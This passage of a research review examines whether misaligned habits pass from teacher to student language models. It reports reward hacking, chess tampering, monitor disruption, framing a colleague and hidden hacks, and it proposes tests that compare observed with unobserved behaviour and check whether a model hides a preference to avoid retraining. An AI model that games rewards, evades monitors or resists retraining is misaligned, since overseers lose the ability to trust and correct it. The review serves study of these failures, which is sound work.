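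The size of the effect is uncertain, because three students trained in the same way made a destructive first choice in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the planning tasks. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, depending on the training run, so the selection of surviving tasks may have carried information. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

Dubiński and colleagues report that the students that cheated at chess won 43.2% of their games, which they could do only by tampering successfully. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers attempted to tamper in at most 7.3% of games. Tampering takes several correct steps, rather than just picking a tool from a menu, so an output bias is a poor explanation.

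The way the researchers made the teacher prevents a firmer conclusion. They searched for a steering vector that maximised

reward = win + *e*/6,

where *win* is 1 for a victory and 0 otherwise, and *e* is a judge's rating, from 0 to 6, of how far the tampering went. The reward favoured tampering even when it failed, and every win required tampering. A teacher that wanted to win and one that simply tended to tamper could both score well. The untrained model already tampered occasionally, so the student may have learned to use a familiar method more often.

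### When models learn to cheat in training

Research on reward hacking bears on whether a narrow habit can grow into something like a malicious purpose. Reward hacking means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The study is evidence about how a habit spreads to a model's other behavior. It doesn't test whether the habit can pass from one model to another, because these models learned to cheat directly and not from a teacher's unrelated data.

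Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. Their tests included questions about the model's views and two situations, Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, that gave it a chance to act badly. The table shows misalignment rates, in per cent, for three of the models that learned to hack.

| Model | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
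|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 32B | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

The first row shows why it is useful to test more than stated opinions. Olmo 7B behaved badly in 65% of the Frame Colleague trials, which nobody would have guessed from its answers to questions. But the tests don't establish that the models had a goal. If a single malicious aim lay behind the bad behaviour, we might expect to see that behaviour wherever it served the aim. Olmo 32B did harm equally often in both situations, but the other two models did so mainly in one. We also can't tell from the rates whether a model would have looked for another method if its first had failed. Golechha and colleagues describe the misalignment as inconsistent. A comparison version of Olmo 7B, which had no opportunity to hack in training, also drifted slightly towards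 misalignment.

Some of the models appeared to conceal what they were doing. A model would work on an honest solution to a programming problem in its written reasoning, then submit a hack that the reasoning never mentioned. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the hack, in which case there was no plan for its reasoning to describe. A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions is therefore not enough to show concealment.

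*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that wider misalignment rose when models began to hack, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. But models that learned to hack under prompts presenting it as acceptable scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. Two models can therefore cheat in the same training environment and behave quite differently elsewhere, so we can't infer from the cheating alone what purpose, if any, lies behind it.

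### Measuring goal-directedness

Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal. A student that always answers "owl" achieves the goal of answering "owl", whether or not it plans. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) addresses this problem by letting researchers define the goal in terms of the state of the world and exclude the system's own actions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

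For a single choice between *n* options, the assumed agent picks option *a* with probability

*q*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(β*U*(*b*)).

*U*(*a*) is how well option *a* is expected to serve the goal, and β is how strongly the agent acts on it. We choose the β that best fits the observed choices, then compute

score = average of [ln *q*(chosen option) + ln *n*].

A score of zero means the assumed goal predicts no better than random guessing. Suppose a student repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which always saves one more owl than the other. It scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 if it saves the extra owl 80% of the time, and zero if it does so half the time. Counting each owl as ten units of utility would not change the score, because β would adjust. The score is also zero for any outcome the system cannot influence.

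A low score might mean only that the student can't work out how to reach the goal. Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), separate ability from willingness by measuring how fully a model uses the capabilities it has. Suppose tests of a student's separate skills suggest it could save ten nests, while acting at random would save two. If it saves six, it has used half of its capacity to do better than chance. They found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed even towards assigned tasks.

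These methods require researchers to guess the goal in advance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes checking whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many reward functions that each give a reward in only a few situations. This might help when nobody knows what a teacher has passed on, but Xu and Rivera have tested the approach only in small artificial environments.

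Goal-directed systems can also be distracted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that performed well when its environment changed without becoming harder and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals still affected its behaviour. An owl student distracted by the word "owl" could therefore have a goal as well as a word bias, and a good test should measure the two separately.

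### Stated and revealed preferences

The favourite-animal question measures a stated preference, which the student can express without giving anything up. Economists contrast stated preferences with revealed preferences, which they infer from choices. Gu, Wang and Han apply the distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), comparing the principles that models endorse in general with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

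Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were still hypothetical. A model told it controls a runaway trolley has no good reason to believe it. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. Many chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

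These choices have real consequences, so they are better evidence than answers about favourite animals. But Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and a model can avoid tedious work without planning to have less of it in future. If an owl student reliably chose owl-related tasks, that would establish such a disposition but not whether the student has a goal.

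The format of the questions also affects the result. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), stated preferences matched forced choices better when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, because this removed weak preferences from the comparison. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match fell to around zero or below. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, and corrected for this statistically.

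### A costly-choice test

The following test would distinguish between an output bias, a disposition and a goal. All of its numbers are invented.

A student model whose teacher favored owls works for a nature reserve and is told to earn points. In each round it chooses one of two jobs and then has to do it. Putting up nest boxes saves a brood of owls, while filing visitor records does nothing for them. A control student, whose teacher favored otters, faces the same choices and has no preference between the jobs when they earn equal points.

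We can describe each student's probability *P* of choosing a particular job by

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *bW* + *dT* + *gO* − *cS*.

*W* is 1 if only this job's description contains the word "owl", −1 if only the other's does, and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if only this job is about owls, −1 if only the other is, and 0 otherwise. *O* is the number of extra broods this job saves compared with the other, and *S* is the number of points the student loses by choosing it. Every student has *c* = 0.069, so losing 20 points divides the odds of choosing the job by four. The student with an output bias has *b* = 1.39, the student with a disposition has *d* = 1.39, and the student with a goal has *g* = 1.39. Each student's other two coefficients among *b*, *d* and *g* are zero. The table shows the resulting percentage of the time that each student chooses the job that saves more owls.

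| Situation | Control | Output bias | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest boxes save one brood and cost no points | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The same, described without the word "owl" | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Nest boxes save one brood and cost 20 points | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nest boxes save two broods and cost 20 points | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Nest boxes save no owls, but repairing a pump saves one brood | 50 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
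| Nest boxes save one brood, but earning 20 extra points pays to save two later | 80 | 50 | 50 | 94 |

Accepting a loss of points does not by itself show that a student has a goal. All three owl students accept a loss of 20 points half the time, because a strong enough pull towards a word can outweigh the points. It is better evidence of a goal if the loss a student accepts rises with the number of owls the job would save. The break-even loss for the student with a goal is 20 points for one brood and 40 for two, while for the other two students it stays at 20 regardless of the number of owls.

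In the pump case, the student reads in a briefing that the nest boxes are useless this year because the nesting site is about to flood. The students with an output bias or a disposition still choose the job that mentions owls, while the student with a goal switches to a job that appears unrelated to owls. On a test split evenly between the first situation in the table and the pump case, the student with a goal would score 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for saving owls, and the other two would score zero.

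The last situation is the easiest to misread because the goal student takes the points 94% of the time, so an observer who counted owl-related jobs would conclude that it cared less about owls than the control did. Repeating the offer with points that can't be spent on owls would correct this mistake, because the goal student's rate of taking them would fall to 50%, while the other students' rates would not change.

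Real students would probably show a mixture of these patterns, and researchers could estimate all the coefficients from the same set of choices. They would have to swap the order of the options. They would also have to test several students, because Dang and colleagues' results varied widely between training runs, and keep the system prompt from training, because a preference acquired from number lists can disappear under a different prompt.

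Small models might fail the pump case because they can't follow the briefing. Researchers could test this by giving the base model the same case with an explicit instruction to save owls. If it chose the pump and the student did not, the student's failure would not be due to a lack of ability. A harder version would leave the consequences out of the briefing, so that the student had to inspect the reserve to find out which job would help. This would rule out a student that had only learned to pick the option with the largest number of owls in its description.

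### Testing for scheming

A student could pass the costly-choice test and still pursue its goal openly. To test for scheming, researchers could first tell the student in some rounds that its developers are watching and in others that nobody will see its choices. It would be worrying if the student chose the nest boxes in 80% of unobserved rounds and 30% of observed ones, while the control student's choices did not differ between the two. But this result would have at least two possible explanations other than scheming.

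The student might have inherited a trigger, like the students that answered in French after a female name. Such triggers don't always transfer. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a prompt contained a certain phrase, and its students' behaviour did not depend on the phrase, although the teacher had only partly learned the rule. To rule out a trigger, researchers could vary how the student learns that it is being observed, for instance by letting it find a log of its own actions. A response tied to particular words should then disappear, but a student that understood its situation should still react.

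The student might also be trying to get a high score from whoever is watching. To test this, researchers could tell it that openly choosing owls will earn full marks in this round. A student that was only trying to score well would then have no reason to hide its preference for owls. A schemer might still hide it if it thought that revealing the preference would lead to retraining.

A more direct test is to tell the student that retraining will remove its preference for owls. The next table shows invented percentages for how often it then chooses the nest boxes.

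| Student | No retraining | Retraining only if it chooses the nest boxes | Retraining whatever it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal but does not scheme | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Takes the announcement as disapproval | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Schemes to protect its goal | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The important comparison is between the last two columns. The student learns from both announcements that its developers dislike the preference, but good behaviour can protect the preference only in the middle column. A student that hides its preference only there is using good behaviour as a means of protecting it. To fully meet Carlsmith's definition, the student would also have to expect more power later as a result.

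*SchemeArena* (2026) contains scenarios that set an agent's long-term goal against its short-term task, along with variants that remove the conflict and would be a useful control for such tests. In the reserve, researchers could remove the conflict by making the nest boxes the job that earns the most points. A schemer would then have nothing to hide, so it should behave the same whether or not anyone was watching. Other variants only imply the long-term goal in the prompts. The prompts for student models trained on unrelated data should not even imply such a goal, because the question is whether training supplied one.

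A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that gave student models trained on unrelated data a tradeoff of this kind, compared their observed and unobserved behaviour, or told them they would be retrained. The search was incomplete, so such a study may exist. Dubiński and colleagues, whose chess experiment comes closest, say they studied simpler stand-ins because more complex forms of misalignment are difficult to elicit and measure reliably.
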